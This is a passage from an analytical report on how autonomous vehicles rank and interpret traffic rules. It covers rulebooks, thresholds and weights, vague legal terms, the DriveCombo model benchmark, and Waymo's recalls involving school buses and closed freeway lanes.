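| | Match with the combined preference |
|---|---|
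| Median annotator | 84.1% |
| Random forest | 82.3% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
| Rulebook, on the pairs it could compare | 78.9% |
| Decision tree | 76.4% |

Disagreement among people explains only part of the rulebook's errors. On pairs where more than 90% of annotators agreed, the rulebook still got about 13% wrong, with a decision tree judging those it could not compare. The random forest, which combines many decision trees, got about 7% wrong.

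The strict ranking also prevented a much worse error. In a pair where the car hit either a pedestrian or a vehicle, 29 of 34 annotators preferred the collision with the vehicle. The random forest and the logistic regression both rated the collision with the pedestrian as better. The rulebook could not do so, because avoiding collisions with pedestrians was its top rule.

The study covered two simple simulated maps in sunny weather, without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. The videos did not always show clearly whether the car had hit anything, which could affect judgements about collisions.

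### Thresholds and uncertain outcomes

Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule when they fall below a threshold learned from data. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, builds thresholds into the rules themselves. A planner has to choose before it knows what other road users will do, so each rule's score for a planned trajectory is uncertain. The designer chooses how to summarise that uncertainty for each rule, for example by the average score, the worst case, or the average of the worst 10% of cases. If the resulting risk is ρ and the designer's threshold is γ, the rule's score becomes

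max(ρ − γ, 0).

All trajectories at or below the threshold score zero, and lower rules decide between them.

A strict ranking needs a threshold like this when it deals with probabilities. Otherwise the rule about making progress would hardly ever count, and the car would never leave the driveway, as in Goodall's example. Suppose the slow path past a queue has a collision risk of one in a million and the quick path has a risk of two in a million. A strict ranking picks the slow path however long it takes. With a threshold of three in a million, both paths score zero on collisions and the car can take the quick one.

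Ignoring small differences between paths can make the comparison circular. Suppose a planner ignores differences in clearance of less than 10 cm and then picks the quicker path. Path P leaves 100 cm, Q leaves 92 cm and R leaves 84 cm, and each is quicker than the one before. Q beats P on time and R beats Q on time, but P beats R on clearance. Wongpiromsarn's thresholds apply to each path's own risk rather than to differences between paths, and the paper proves that no such circle can arise.

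The designer still has to justify the thresholds, and the ranking is still strict just above them. The car must choose a path with a risk of 3.1 in a million over one with 3.2, however slow the safer path is. Wongpiromsarn also describes a motorway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80, so that both obeying the limit and matching the traffic may increase the risk of an accident. If collisions outrank the speed limit, then without a threshold any predicted reduction in risk would justify driving at 80. With a threshold, the car speeds only if keeping to 65 is too dangerous, and the designer has to decide what level of risk is too dangerous.

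### Weights

Adding up weighted scores avoids the problem of trivial violations, because a serious breach of a minor rule can outweigh a slight breach of a major one. However, it also allows a large enough gain in comfort to outweigh a safety violation.

A designer can combine weights with a strict order, using weights only where they consider a trade-off acceptable. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats weights as the special case in which all rules have equal rank, and a strict order as the case in which every rule has its own rank. A designer could, for example, weigh clearance on the left against clearance on the right and still rank both strictly below avoiding pedestrians.

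Weights can also reproduce a strict order. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses a reward in which satisfying one rule counts for more than satisfying all the lower rules together. With four rules, weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 would do this, since 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1. But if the weights kept doubling, the top weight for 200 rules would be 2¹⁹⁹, or about 8 × 10⁵⁹, and ordinary computer arithmetic would lose the lowest rules to rounding. With a dozen priority groups, the top weight would be only 2¹¹, or 2,048.

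This trick depends on each rule being either satisfied or broken. When violations are measured by degree, a large enough breach of a lower-ranked rule can still outweigh a small breach of a higher-ranked one.

### When the right order depends on the situation

A ranking that suits ordinary traffic may be wrong for an ambulance on duty, which may have good reason to drive against the traffic. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, a benchmark published in February 2026, therefore organise 19 rules into seven groups that a designer can reorder:

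- safety-critical rules, such as avoiding collisions;
- road compliance, such as staying on the correct side;
- safety-enhancing rules, such as keeping clear of other vehicles;
- precautionary measures;
- social interpretability, meaning driving that others can predict;
- progress towards the destination;
- passenger comfort.

For the ambulance, progress may move above road compliance in the ranking. Social interpretability matters more in dense traffic, where hesitation confuses people. For a car with weak brakes, precautions and clearance should rank higher.

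Chang and colleagues tested their default order on the Reasonable Crowd data, leaving out progress and comfort because the data were unsuitable for testing those two. The order matched 80.9% of the annotators' preferences. They then looked for the best order for each of the 92 scenarios, which raised the figure to about 86%, and concluded that people's priorities depend on context.

That conclusion is plausible, but the increase is weak evidence for it. Each scenario has only about 18 pairs, and with the safety-critical group fixed at the top, the other four groups can be ordered in 24 ways. Choosing the best of those orders and scoring it on the same pairs used to choose it would probably raise the match even if context made no difference.

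One of Chang and colleagues' examples suggests another explanation. Several pedestrians walk close to the car, and under the default order the car should change lanes to restore the clearance, but most annotators wanted it to keep going straight. The search matched their preferences better by ranking predictability above clearance, but Chang and colleagues also suggest counting a violation differently when someone else causes it. That would change the clearance rule without changing the order, much as Censi and colleagues separated at-fault collisions from other collisions.

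The wording of a rule can matter about as much as its rank. When Chang and colleagues judged the correct-side rule by the position of the car's centre instead of its whole body, the preferred drive changed in 69 pairs and the overall match fell from 81.0% to 79.0%. Using a different definition of which vehicles count as being in front, left or right changed only 23 preferences, but it changed which rule decided the comparison in 251 cases. A developer using the rulebook to explain the car's choices would have given a different reason in each of those cases.

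*ScenicRules* also discusses the Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Under the default order this is a mistake however large the puddle, because staying on the correct side ranks at least two groups above comfort. A designer who disagrees could add "if the oncoming lane is clearly empty, use a different order". This is an ordinary if-then rule, as are the adjustments for ambulances, dense traffic and weak brakes, so if-then rules would select the ranking that resolves the conflict.

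The benchmark contains 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on Californian collision reports. Chang and colleagues used it to test a simple path-following program and a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. The two programs broke at least one rule in 77% to 99% of simulated drives, depending on the set of scenarios. These rates are less alarming than they sound, because breaking any of the rules counts and neither program represents the best driving software of 2026. The benchmark's overall score adds up the priority weights of the rules a car has broken, regardless of how badly it broke them, so a brief drift out of lane counts the same as a long one.

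### Who sets the order

Censi and colleagues consider only the ends of the ranking settled, with human safety at the top and comfort and progress at the bottom. They argue that national regulations, developed after an informed public debate, should rank the rules on safety and liability, because engineers should not make those choices. Manufacturers would rank the remaining rules and could learn minor settings from local drivers, such as how much room to leave when passing, since the higher-ranked safety rules would stay fixed.

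In Aptiv's *Structured AI and Rulebooks*, the company's own team defines the foundational rules, and public officials can use the structure as a guide when they write regulations. Aptiv would benefit if regulators adopted its design.

Public opinion could settle some of the ranking. In the Reasonable Crowd study, more than 90% of annotators agreed on 45% of the pairs of drives, and they split 60–40 or more evenly on only 11%. But the 65 annotators were online workers, not a representative sample of the public. They also compared particular drives, and agreement about drives does not always translate into a ranking of rules. For example, the 14 people who unanimously accepted a slight drift onto the wrong side of the road might still want the rule against it to come first when the drift is large.

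Bench-Capon and Modgil rank values instead of rules and use the ordering to decide when and how to violate a norm, which they illustrate with a traffic example. They too have to consider what makes an ordering acceptable.

### Running a rulebook in real time

Following a strict ranking of rules exactly is slow. The planner first minimises violations at the top level, then at the next level without making the top one worse, and so on down. With four levels and a final step for performance, it must run five optimisations every time the car replans, which often happens ten or more times a second.

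Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) use a single weighted optimisation instead. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, published in July, describes their research prototype at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. The controller plans three seconds ahead and replans ten times a second. It sorts nine families of rules into four tiers, with weights of 10⁸ for safety, 10⁵ for traffic regulations, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency. Only the physical limits on steering, acceleration and speed are absolute. At each step the controller records how far it relaxed each rule, so an engineer can review this later.

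On a workstation, the median planning time was 28 milliseconds, but the slowest plan took 5.74 seconds. The researchers then set the software to stop after 90 milliseconds and use the best plan found so far. The limit took effect in about 12% of cases and cut the longest planning time to 104 milliseconds.

They tested the controller in 150 simulated scenarios based on Waymo recordings and graded it with a separate set of 25 rules. Two of these compare the car's path with the recorded human driver's, so the researchers reported them separately. On the 16 rules about safety and traffic regulations, the average compliance was:

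| Driver | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Recorded human | 93.7% |
| Weighted controller | 93.6% |
| Simple reactive controller | 91.8% |
| Planner in the style of PDM-Closed | 91.5% |

Although the average does not show it, the controller did 2.9 percentage points worse than the human at staying off surfaces where cars cannot drive and 2.3 points worse at keeping to the speed limit. The controller had perfect information about its surroundings and slightly favoured staying close to the human's recorded path.

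The researchers graded the driving on 25 rules, but the controller has no specific term for 12 of them, including those on stop signs and yielding at crosswalks. It still scored 98.8% on stop signs. Compliance here is the share of all time steps without a violation, so a rule that rarely applies gets a high score almost automatically.

To test whether the tiers helped, the researchers gave all four the same weight. The gap to the human grew from 0.04 to 0.91 points, or to 1.03 points when the shared weight was high. This suggests that the order of the tiers matters, not just the size of the penalties. However, both results lie within the original controller's margin of uncertainty, which runs from 1.07 points worse than the human to 0.52 points better.

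Hajieghrary and colleagues state plainly that their weights only favour the higher tiers and do not guarantee priority. One reason is that the controller squares each violation before weighting it, which makes very small violations almost free. In the earlier example of the cyclist near the kerb, a clearance weight of 100 without squaring made the car move the full 0.3 m. With squaring and the same comfort cost, the planner minimises

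100·(0.3 − y)² + 5y,

and the car stops 2.5 cm short. A weight of 1,000 reduces the shortfall to 2.5 mm, but no finite weight removes it.

In an August follow-up, *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) prove that this happens whenever obeying the higher rule makes the plan worse in other respects. For a simplified class of planning problems, they can calculate weights that, without squaring, give exactly the same plan as the strict order. In nine of eleven types of driving scenario, these weights were nearly equal across the tiers, whereas the standard recipe uses 100, 10 and 1.

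The calculated weights stay valid only briefly, because the right values depend on which rules are constraining the car at that moment. No single set stayed valid through a whole simulated drive, and the typical set was already invalid by the next planning step. The researchers propose using weights most of the time and switching to the slower, exact method when a monitor detects that the weights no longer preserve the rules' order, but their monitor caught only some of these failures.

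## Vague terms in traffic rules and models trained to interpret them

A rulebook can rank R4 above R2, but the planner must still determine whether R4 applies. R4 prohibits entering the oncoming lane when another vehicle is "too close", and rankings and weights don't define how close that is. Traffic law contains many such terms, and lawyers distinguish several ways a rule's wording can leave a case unsettled.

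### No vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. An ordinary car is clearly a vehicle, and Hart called such cases the core of the rule. He placed bicycles, roller skates and toy cars in the penumbra, where it is uncertain whether the rule applies. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, uses the example to distinguish vagueness, open texture and unforeseen exceptions.

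A term is vague if it has borderline cases that people can foresee. A rule that requires headlights after dark is vague about dusk, although it is clear about noon and midnight. Some rules are vague in almost every situation. Montana required drivers only to keep to a "reasonable" and "prudent" speed until a court struck the rule down in 1998.

Open texture is the possibility that even a precise term will become vague when something unexpected turns up. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea, and J.L. Austin illustrated it with a bird that passes every test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. The word "driver" in traffic law is another example. Hardly anyone had to ask who a car's driver was until some cars had nobody at the wheel. Prakken lists the person in the seat, the vehicle and the manufacturer as possible drivers.

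In an unforeseen exception, the rule's wording is clear but obeying it gives a bad result. Hart's critic Lon Fuller asked whether Hart's ban on vehicles in a park would keep out a working military truck that local patriots wanted to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. Schauer prefers another of Fuller's examples, a ban on sleeping in a railway station that applies to a passenger who nods off while waiting for a late train. The passenger is asleep, so a better definition of "sleeping" wouldn't help. Similarly, a rule against stopping on a motorway clearly covers a car that stops because someone is lying in the lane.

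Hart thought that legal rules always remain open to new exceptions. Schauer replies that a legal system can choose to accept some bad results, because the alternative is to let judges and police officers rewrite rules whenever they think they know better. He defends this view further in *On the Open Texture of Law* (2011). Car makers must likewise choose between letting the software depart from a clear rule when the result looks bad and accepting that the car will sometimes do something pointless because the rule requires it.

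### "Danger", "impede" and "safe gap"

Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids behaviour that causes danger on the road or impedes traffic, or that might do so. Most Dutch driving rules are much more concrete, and Prakken counts only three articles, including this one, as genuinely open.

Article 5 affects more rules than that count suggests. It covers dangerous behaviour that no specific rule forbids, and as the higher law it also overrides the specific rules. A program that compiles the Dutch rules into plain conditionals therefore has to add "and this would not cause danger or impede traffic" to every one. This adds a vague condition even to the duty to keep right, which was already somewhat vague because "as far as possible" must mean as far as is reasonable in the traffic rather than as far as the kerb allows.

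The "safe gap" in rule 171 of the Highway Code is vague in the ordinary way. A gap of 20 seconds is safe at most junctions and a gap of 2 seconds is not, but there is no obvious point in between where one becomes the other. This leads to an old paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* gives a version about tyres: losing one molecule of rubber never turns a good tyre into a bald one, so no tyre ever goes bald. For gaps, the argument runs as follows:

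1. A gap of 20 seconds is safe.
2. If a gap is safe, a gap that is 0.01 seconds shorter is also safe.
3. After 1,800 applications of step 2, a gap of 2 seconds is safe.

Software that stored the first two statements as rules would derive the third without a logical error. To prevent this, somebody has to choose a number as the boundary, even though nothing justifies choosing one particular hundredth of a second over another.

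The meaning of a term can also depend on what the rule is for. In *Garner v Burr*, an English case reported in 1951, a man had pulled a chicken coop along the road on iron wheels. The law required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres. The magistrates decided that the coop was not a vehicle, but the appeal court disagreed because the law was meant to protect road surfaces. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the answer might have been different under a tax on vehicles or a rule that vehicles must keep left. A programmer who defines "vehicle" once and reuses the definition in every rule will miss these differences.

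Some terms are hard for a car to apply even though they are not vague. Dutch drivers must give way to people who move with difficulty, and must not cut across military columns or motorised funeral processions. People usually recognise these at a glance, but a car may not. Better perception could solve that problem, but even a perfect view of the junction would not settle whether a 6-second gap is safe.

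### Stopped for driving too slowly

A police stop in Mountain View, California, in November 2015 shows how people can dispute vague terms in traffic rules. A Google self-driving car was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone on a main road. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A first for Google's self-driving car* (2015), an officer saw traffic backing up, pulled alongside and stopped the car to talk to its operators, but didn't write a ticket. Google had capped the prototypes' speed at 25 mph for safety and because it wanted them to feel "friendly and approachable", according to a statement printed by Fortune (2015).

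Section 22400 of California's Vehicle Code bans driving so slowly as to "impede or block the normal and reasonable movement of traffic", unless the low speed is necessary for safe operation, results from a gradient or is needed to comply with the law.

People largely agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether the rule covered them. The Christian Science Monitor's *What happens when a police officer pulls over a robotic car?* reported that the car was obstructing traffic in violation of the section. Richard Masoner of the blog Cyclelicious, whose criticism appeared in Streetsblog California (2015), pointed out that two other lanes were free for passing. He also thought the police were putting speed ahead of safety on a road that was dangerous for pedestrians.

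The exceptions are just as arguable. A cap of 25 mph may make a prototype safer, but that doesn't show it was *necessary* for safe operation. The police classed the car as a neighbourhood electric vehicle, which may use only roads with limits of 35 mph or less. Their statement, quoted in Inverse's *Google's Driverless Car Is Pulled Over for Driving Too Slowly*, confirmed that the car was allowed on this road. Waymo's *A need for the right speed* (2015) responds to a question about why the company built this kind of vehicle instead of "a full speed automobile". If California allows slow vehicles on 35 mph roads, it would be odd if driving there at their usual speed were enough to break the law. But a slow vehicle can pull over when a queue forms. The police issued no ticket, so there was no charge for a court to decide.

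This rule is easy to write in any of the formalisms discussed so far. A defeasible logic can list the three exceptions, and a temporal logic can require the queue to last for some time. Neither logic helps decide whether the car impedes drivers who could change lanes and pass it.

### What this does to the third premise

Richer logics suit the structure of traffic law, but as Prakken warned, they cannot determine how its vague terms apply. The stalled-van example shows how much can depend on the way those terms are applied.

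Suppose the ambulance is behind the car, and passing the van would take 8 seconds. An oncoming vehicle travelling at 15 m/s is 150 m from the point where the car would be back in its own lane, so it will get there in 10 seconds, 2 seconds after the car. If "too close" means a gap of less than 1 second, R4 doesn't apply and the car makes way for the ambulance. If it means a gap of less than 3 seconds, R4 applies and the car stays, even though the rules, their ranking and the measurements are the same.

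Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have tried to interpret vague terms by reasoning from past cases. HYPO, a system that Kevin Ashley described in 1990, takes the facts of a dispute and produces arguments for both sides, citing precedents. That helps a lawyer prepare for court, but a car needs one reliable conclusion about how to drive. A model trained on court decisions might supply one, but Prakken thinks this would require many decided cases, a known and stable set of relevant factors, and largely consistent judgments. He finds that Dutch case law on traffic accidents doesn't meet these conditions.

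Court cases still contain some guidance. Under Dutch law, the owner of a motor vehicle that hits a pedestrian or cyclist must normally pay damages, unless the accident was due to circumstances beyond the driver's control. Courts rarely accept that excuse. They expect drivers to anticipate cyclists without lights and people who suddenly cross the road, and to take extra care near bus stops and crossings. Prakken suggests using such cases to write test scenarios, even if the car never reasons about them.

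The third premise of the argument under test was that richer logics can represent how driving norms interact. Prakken's conclusion supports this premise if "interact" means how the rules combine once somebody has decided which conditions hold, but counts against it if the logic must also derive what the car should do from a description of the scene. Plain conditionals have the same gap, so vague terms give designers no reason to prefer one over the other. A formal version does help engineers locate a disagreement. For example, two who argue about the ambulance can see that they agree on the ranking and differ only over the safety margin.

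### Replacing words with numbers

Prakken argues that a car only needs a policy that keeps it within the law, such as a minimum gap in seconds or a test that it must pass, rather than a model of the full legal meaning of an open term. He suggests that industry and government could agree on these standards, perhaps drawing on the internal guidelines that insurers use to settle liability between themselves. Engineers would still have to record which regulation each number stands for, so that they could revise the number when the law changed.

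In the Netherlands, drivers must stop at a yellow light unless they are so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. How close that is depends on how hard it is reasonable to brake. A car travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) that responds in half a second covers 7 m before it brakes. If braking at up to 3 m/s² is reasonable, it needs another 14²/6 ≈ 33 m, or 40 m in total. If 5 m/s² is reasonable, it needs only about 27 m in total. If the light changes when the car is 33 m away, the car may therefore drive on under the 3 m/s² limit but must stop under the 5 m/s² limit. The reasonable limit would be different on a wet road or with a lorry close behind.

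A manufacturer can avoid some of this vagueness by designing the car to stay out of doubtful cases. Dutch law bans unnecessary noise and allows drivers to use the horn only to avert danger. A car that sounds its horn only when a collision is seconds away will comply with both rules, whatever "unnecessary" means.

A cautious threshold works only when the law prohibits errors in just one direction. Google's 25 mph cap, which stood in for a safe speed, kept the car well clear of causing "danger" but made it slow enough to "impede" traffic. A car that waits for a very large gap at a busy junction has the same problem. Prakken expects thresholds to be harder to find for broad clauses like Article 5 than for narrower terms, and this conflict between safety and traffic flow is probably a large part of the reason.

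Thresholds also bring back the problem of unforeseen exceptions, because someone chooses the number with ordinary cases in mind and the car then applies it in all cases. Even if manufacturers and a ministry agreed on a number, it wouldn't necessarily bind a court unless lawmakers wrote it into the regulations. These drawbacks seem acceptable for terms such as "safe gap", where almost any sensible number is better than none. They are harder to accept for "danger", which is in the law partly to cover hazards that nobody thought to measure.

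### Rules and standards

Legal writers often distinguish precise rules, such as speed limits, from open-ended standards, such as bans on careless driving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traffic law uses both because speed is easy to measure, but people drive carelessly in too many ways for any one measurement to cover. Lawmakers therefore leave it partly to drivers, and later to courts, to decide what counts as careless. An agreed threshold turns part of a standard into a rule, which is easier to program but covers new cases less well.

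Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. A regulator could partly judge whether vehicles meet this safety standard from a fleet's accident record, without defining a safe gap, but the standard gives a planner little help in deciding whether a particular gap is safe.

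Dutch liability law is stricter. Prakken writes that when two motor vehicles collide, only a perfect driver can fully escape liability. That standard also leaves the details unspecified, but it pushes designers towards caution.

Sartor and colleagues would hold people and machines to the same duty of care and code of conduct. They acknowledge that this is difficult because the Highway Code uses phrases such as "take extra care", which people know how to follow but software may not. They leave open-textured terms and common sense out of their encoding, for future work.

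### Testing models on rules that conflict

Applying a standard requires judgement, which developers hope to supply with trained models. A model trained on many examples might recognise a safe gap or a dangerous manoeuvre without a written definition. The benchmark *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) tests how well such models apply traffic rules, including rules that conflict.

The researchers used language models, with human checks, to split the driving manuals and traffic codes of five countries into single rules. They labelled each rule as an obligation, prohibition or permission, and paired rules about the same action. A pair counted as a conflict if one rule required the action and the other forbade it, or if both were speed rules and no speed satisfied both. A language model then wrote a scene and a multiple-choice question for each rule or pair. The scenes became short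 image sequences in the CARLA simulator. The benchmark has about 70,000 four-option questions at five levels.

Ma and colleagues tested 14 models that accept both images and text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the three strongest proprietary models and the strongest open one, GLM-4.5V.

| Level | GPT-5 pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GLM-4.5V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
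| 1: a single rule | 86.9 | 83.8 | 85.7 | 80.4 |
| 2: compatible rules about fixed features, such as signs | 83.7 | 82.2 | 77.2 | 78.5 |
| 3: compatible rules about other road users | 72.1 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| 4: a compatible mixture of both | 69.8 | 69.6 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| 5: conflicting rules | 44.2 | 44.0 | 43.1 | 41.9 |

Random guessing would score 25%, so the scores on conflict questions overstate how many answers the models knew. If GPT-5 pro knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, it knew about (44.2 − 25)/75 ≈ 26% of the conflict answers, compared with 83% of the single-rule answers.

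Poor vision explains only a little of this. When the researchers replaced the images with written descriptions, GPT-5 pro's score on conflicts rose to just 47.4%. Thirty human drivers who answered 100 questions from each level got more than 98% right.

Adding more rules to a scene made the questions harder at every level. These are GPT-5 pro's scores:

| Rules in the scene | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
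|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.7 | 72.1 | 69.8 | 44.2 |
| 3 | 77.9 | 69.8 | 65.7 | 42.2 |
| 4 | 68.7 | 64.9 | 58.3 | 37.3 |
| 5 | 61.3 | 59.2 | 55.0 | 34.8 |

Ma and colleagues write that strong models lose more than 20 points when a scene has four or five rules. For GPT-5 pro, that is true only at level 2, where the rules don't conflict. The model apparently has trouble keeping track of several rules even when it doesn't have to choose between them. Some smaller models did worse than chance on conflicts among five rules. Llama 3.2 scored 8.7%, so it was not simply guessing.

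The researchers also tried to improve five of the open models. For Qwen3-VL 8B, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the score on conflicts from 35.0% to 36.8%, and adding relevant passages from the rule books raised it to 40.9%. Fine-tuning the model on DriveCombo's training questions as well raised it to 60.2%, the best result of any fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning on similar questions therefore helped much more than providing the text of the rules.

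### What counts as a right answer

To mark the conflict questions, Ma and colleagues needed to know which rule should win. They used one fixed order, for which they cite Chinese traffic law:

1. pedestrian safety
2. making way for emergency vehicles
3. directions from people controlling traffic on site
4. traffic lights
5. traffic signs
6. road markings
7. right of way between road users
8. defensive driving
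9. emergency exceptions

The instructions given to the tested models, as printed in the paper, don't include this order. A model could therefore lose marks for a defensible answer. For example, if an ambulance is behind the car and an officer signals the car to stay put, this order favours the ambulance. The Dutch code, which is not among the five in the benchmark, puts the officer's instruction above the other traffic rules.

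Differences between national laws probably don't explain most of the errors, though. If they did, the models should have done better on questions about China than on questions about the United States, but the six proprietary models averaged 42.4% on Chinese conflicts and 42.7% on American ones.

The conflict questions also test vagueness. Ma and colleagues told the question-writing model to put each scene in a borderline condition, so that whoever answered had to decide whether a rule applied. For example, the model was to describe how the car's sensors were behaving instead of using the words "poor visibility". They also told it to make the correct answer "counterintuitive but reasonable", so that the safest option would not always be right. A wrong answer may mean that the tested model ranked the rules differently or that it interpreted a vague term differently, and the score doesn't show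 which.

Ma and colleagues take the drivers' 98% agreement as evidence that their benchmark is reliable, but they don't say whether the drivers knew the priority order. If the drivers didn't know it, such close agreement on borderline conflicts would be surprising, because the people Bhuiyan and colleagues asked about borderline overtaking in Queensland agreed with the software only about 59% of the time.

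The checking process raises another doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, and each question was accepted only if Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 pro all approved it after seeing the proposed answer and its explanation. The same three models later got more than half of the conflict questions wrong when they had to answer without seeing either. Either the explanation supplied something that the question left out, or the models approved answers too readily. Human experts checked a random 5% of the accepted questions. One of the worked examples in the question-writing instructions wrongly marks option B as correct, although its explanation supports option A.

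Fine-tuning could have taught the models the priority order through examples, since the training questions came from the same process. But it raised Qwen3-VL 8B's scores by 14 to 21 points at every level, including those without conflicts, so much of the gain probably came from general practice with the questions. After fine-tuning, the model still got about 40% of the conflicts wrong. A list of nine items should have been easy to learn, so the hidden order was probably not the only difficulty.

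### From answering questions to driving

There is little evidence that better answers about rules lead to better driving. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned two models on DriveCombo and measured how far their planned paths were from those of expert drivers in nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. They report that one model's average error fell by 17.3%, from 3.24 m to 2.68 m. However, the errors they list for that model at one, two and three seconds are 1.27, 3.29 and 3.92 m, which average 2.83 m, a reduction of about 13%. Training on DriveQA, an earlier collection of questions about single rules, had already reduced the error to 2.91 m, so DriveCombo's questions about several rules reduced it by roughly 8 cm more. The error also measures only how close a path is to a human driver's, not whether it is lawful.

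In a separate test, two older end-to-end planners drove 15 short routes built from DriveCombo scenes, and each succeeded on two (13.3%). Their success rates on the standard benchmark were only slightly higher, at 15% and 16.4%, but their overall driving scores fell by more than a third on the new scenes.

Considerably stronger models have replaced all the language models in the study, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models could do at the end of 2026. A better model would not solve the problem with the answer key, because someone must decide which rule takes priority and what the vague terms cover before a model's answer to a conflict can be marked right or wrong.

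A model that learns "safe gap" from recorded traffic learns the gaps that people accept, and the German recordings suggest that many of those drivers follow too closely. A model trained on labelled examples learns the judgement of whoever labelled them. Learning from examples can still be better than using a single number, because examples can reflect rain, speed and the view of the road together. But an engineer can read and dispute a 3-second threshold much more easily than a boundary learned from thousands of labels.

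A more promising approach would be to let the model judge whether the oncoming vehicle is too close and let a written ranking of the rules determine what follows. Dagda and colleagues divided the work in a similar way during training. DriveCombo doesn't test this approach, because each model has to interpret the scene and rank the rules in a single answer. Putting the priority order in the instructions and asking separately which rules apply would show which task is hard for the models.

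## Robotaxis facing police directions, closed lanes and failed signals

Robotaxis already have to interpret scenes and rank norms on public roads, and when they do it badly, the company sometimes has to explain why. US law requires a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and recall the vehicles, which for robotaxis usually means updating their software. The report describes the defect and the remedy, so it is better evidence about causes than a passenger's video.

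The report doesn't describe the car's software. Waymo combines learned models with a checking layer and keeps the details of both private. When a car breaks a traffic rule, its software may have contained a bad written rule or applied a good one to the wrong facts, or it may be that no written rule was involved. An incident alone therefore doesn't show that an if-then rule failed.

### Stopped school buses

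American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on too early.

Waymo explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software also had features to keep the cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A car that was yielding to a bus could conclude that it was in the way of that same bus, or of another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the path. As conditionals, the two norms might look like this:

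```
B1:  school bus with red lights flashing or stop arm out  =>  stay stopped
B2:  in the way of a priority vehicle                     =>  move on
```

Waymo's remedy gave staying stopped priority over moving on. Either a priority relation between B1 and B2 or an exception to B2 would do this, so the case needs only the simplest tools for handling conflicts. But Waymo's word "prioritize" could describe a written ranking, a weight in a cost function or a tendency a network learned in training.

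The software already had features for priority vehicles, but the cars started driving on only after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, they sometimes judged that they were impeding a vehicle when they met a stopped school bus. The missing ranking had apparently been harmless as long as B2's condition stayed false in those encounters. As with the driver-assistance functions that Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested, the fault arose from the interaction between parts that could each seem fine alone.

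Wrong priorities explain only part of the car's behavior, because the car also mispredicted what the bus would do. A bus with its stop arm out isn't about to move, so a car that predicted this would have had no reason to get out of its way.

Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions from this behaviour, and had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA began reviewing the remedy on 9 November 2026, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Schools recorded a total of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

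If most of the incidents came after the ranking was corrected, something else was probably wrong too. One possibility is that the cars did not always recognise that B1 applied. In a letter to Waymo about the incident behind the first federal investigation, NHTSA describes a car that approached from a side street, on the right of the stopped bus, and passed in front of it. A better ranking of B1 over B2 would not help a car in that position recognise that B1 applies even though it isn't following the bus or meeting it head-on.

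### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly driven into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. The dates are all in 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates its cars, and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
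| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 17 November | Waymo has halted freeway driving nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall over closed lanes |

Two norms interacted here as well, since a car must both stay out of closed lanes and avoid hazards on the freeway. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the May incidents to giving too much priority to other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. Waymo doesn't say how many of the seven cars made each mistake, and for the Phoenix incidents it mentions only the recognition failure.

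One passenger's account fits better with the car failing to recognize that the lane was closed. Elliot Slade, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), said that the car sped up to about 70 mph in the construction lane. If the software had detected the closure and entered the lane anyway to avoid something, it would have had less reason to accelerate there. This is only one ride, though, and a passenger can't see what the software detected.

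The June remedy addressed both causes. It also made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. This rule is sensible for a car that is unsure of the facts, because it applies even when the car can't confirm that it is in one.

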